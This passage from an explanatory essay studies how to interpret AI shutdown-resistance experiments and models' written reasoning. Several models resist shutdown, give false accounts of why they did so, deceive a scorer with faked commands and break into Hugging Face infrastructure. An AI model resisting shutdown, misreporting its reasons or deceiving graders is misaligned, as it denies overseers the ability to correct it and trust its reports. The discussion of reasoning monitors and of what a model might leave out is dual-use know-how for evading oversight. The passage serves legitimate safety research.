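In 2025 Google DeepMind had Gemini classify what the model wrote just after the shutdown notice, and people checked a sample. The model wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance. The percentage rose because failures without signs of suspicion fell from about 620 to 20 per 1,000 runs, while those with such signs fell only from about 310 to 140. The rise therefore does not show that the instruction made the model more suspicious. It is still unclear whether suspicion causes resistance, because the team did not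 report how often the model was suspicious when it complied.

Suspecting a test can make a model resist shutdown more or less. Gemini sometimes treated getting past the shutdown as the real puzzle, which would make it resist more. By contrast, Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which models showed more self-preservation when they stated that the situation was real. An observer therefore cannot correct for suspicion by assuming that a model always behaves better, or always worse, when it notices a test.

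In the 2026 incident the agents knew they were being tested, and they kept going because of a false belief about how they would be graded. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and reported that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Those instructions may restrain the model, but they may also make the situation look like ordinary use, where there is no grade to earn. To find out, researchers would have to vary the signs of a test separately from the instructions, as Marken varied the gap between cursor and target without changing their heights.

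### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike a thermostat or a fielder, many models write out their reasoning before they act. An observer can use this reasoning as evidence, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produce its behaviour.

OpenAI did not show its models' reasoning to outside users in 2025, so Schlatter and colleagues asked the models afterwards to explain themselves. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to allow it. Others said they had ignored the request to allow shutdown because it came from the user, whose instructions ranked below the developer's. If that had been the reason, they should have complied when the researchers moved the request into the developer's message, but they resisted more.

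Google DeepMind used written reasoning more successfully. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it was trying to save its work, and from this the team predicted which change to the instructions would end the resistance. The prediction was correct for Gemini and two other models whose reasoning the team had not used. Written reasoning can suggest a candidate goal, but the team tested it by changing the instructions.

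In 2026 METR could read the full reasoning of about 1,300 runs. The agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. Their actions were in some ways less reliable evidence than their reasoning, because at least 96 of the runs, or about 7 per cent, contained commands that agents had faked to test ways of misleading the scorer. METR suggests that the agents may have been open because OpenAI's policy is to try not to train on written reasoning. Such training would teach a model what to leave out.

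It is easier to check whether an agent's reasoning reveals its actions than whether it reveals its motives. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The reasoning only had to mention what the agents were doing. To judge motive, the stated reason must also be what led to the action, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

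Many runs were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read most of the material themselves and relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident of detecting such a lie.
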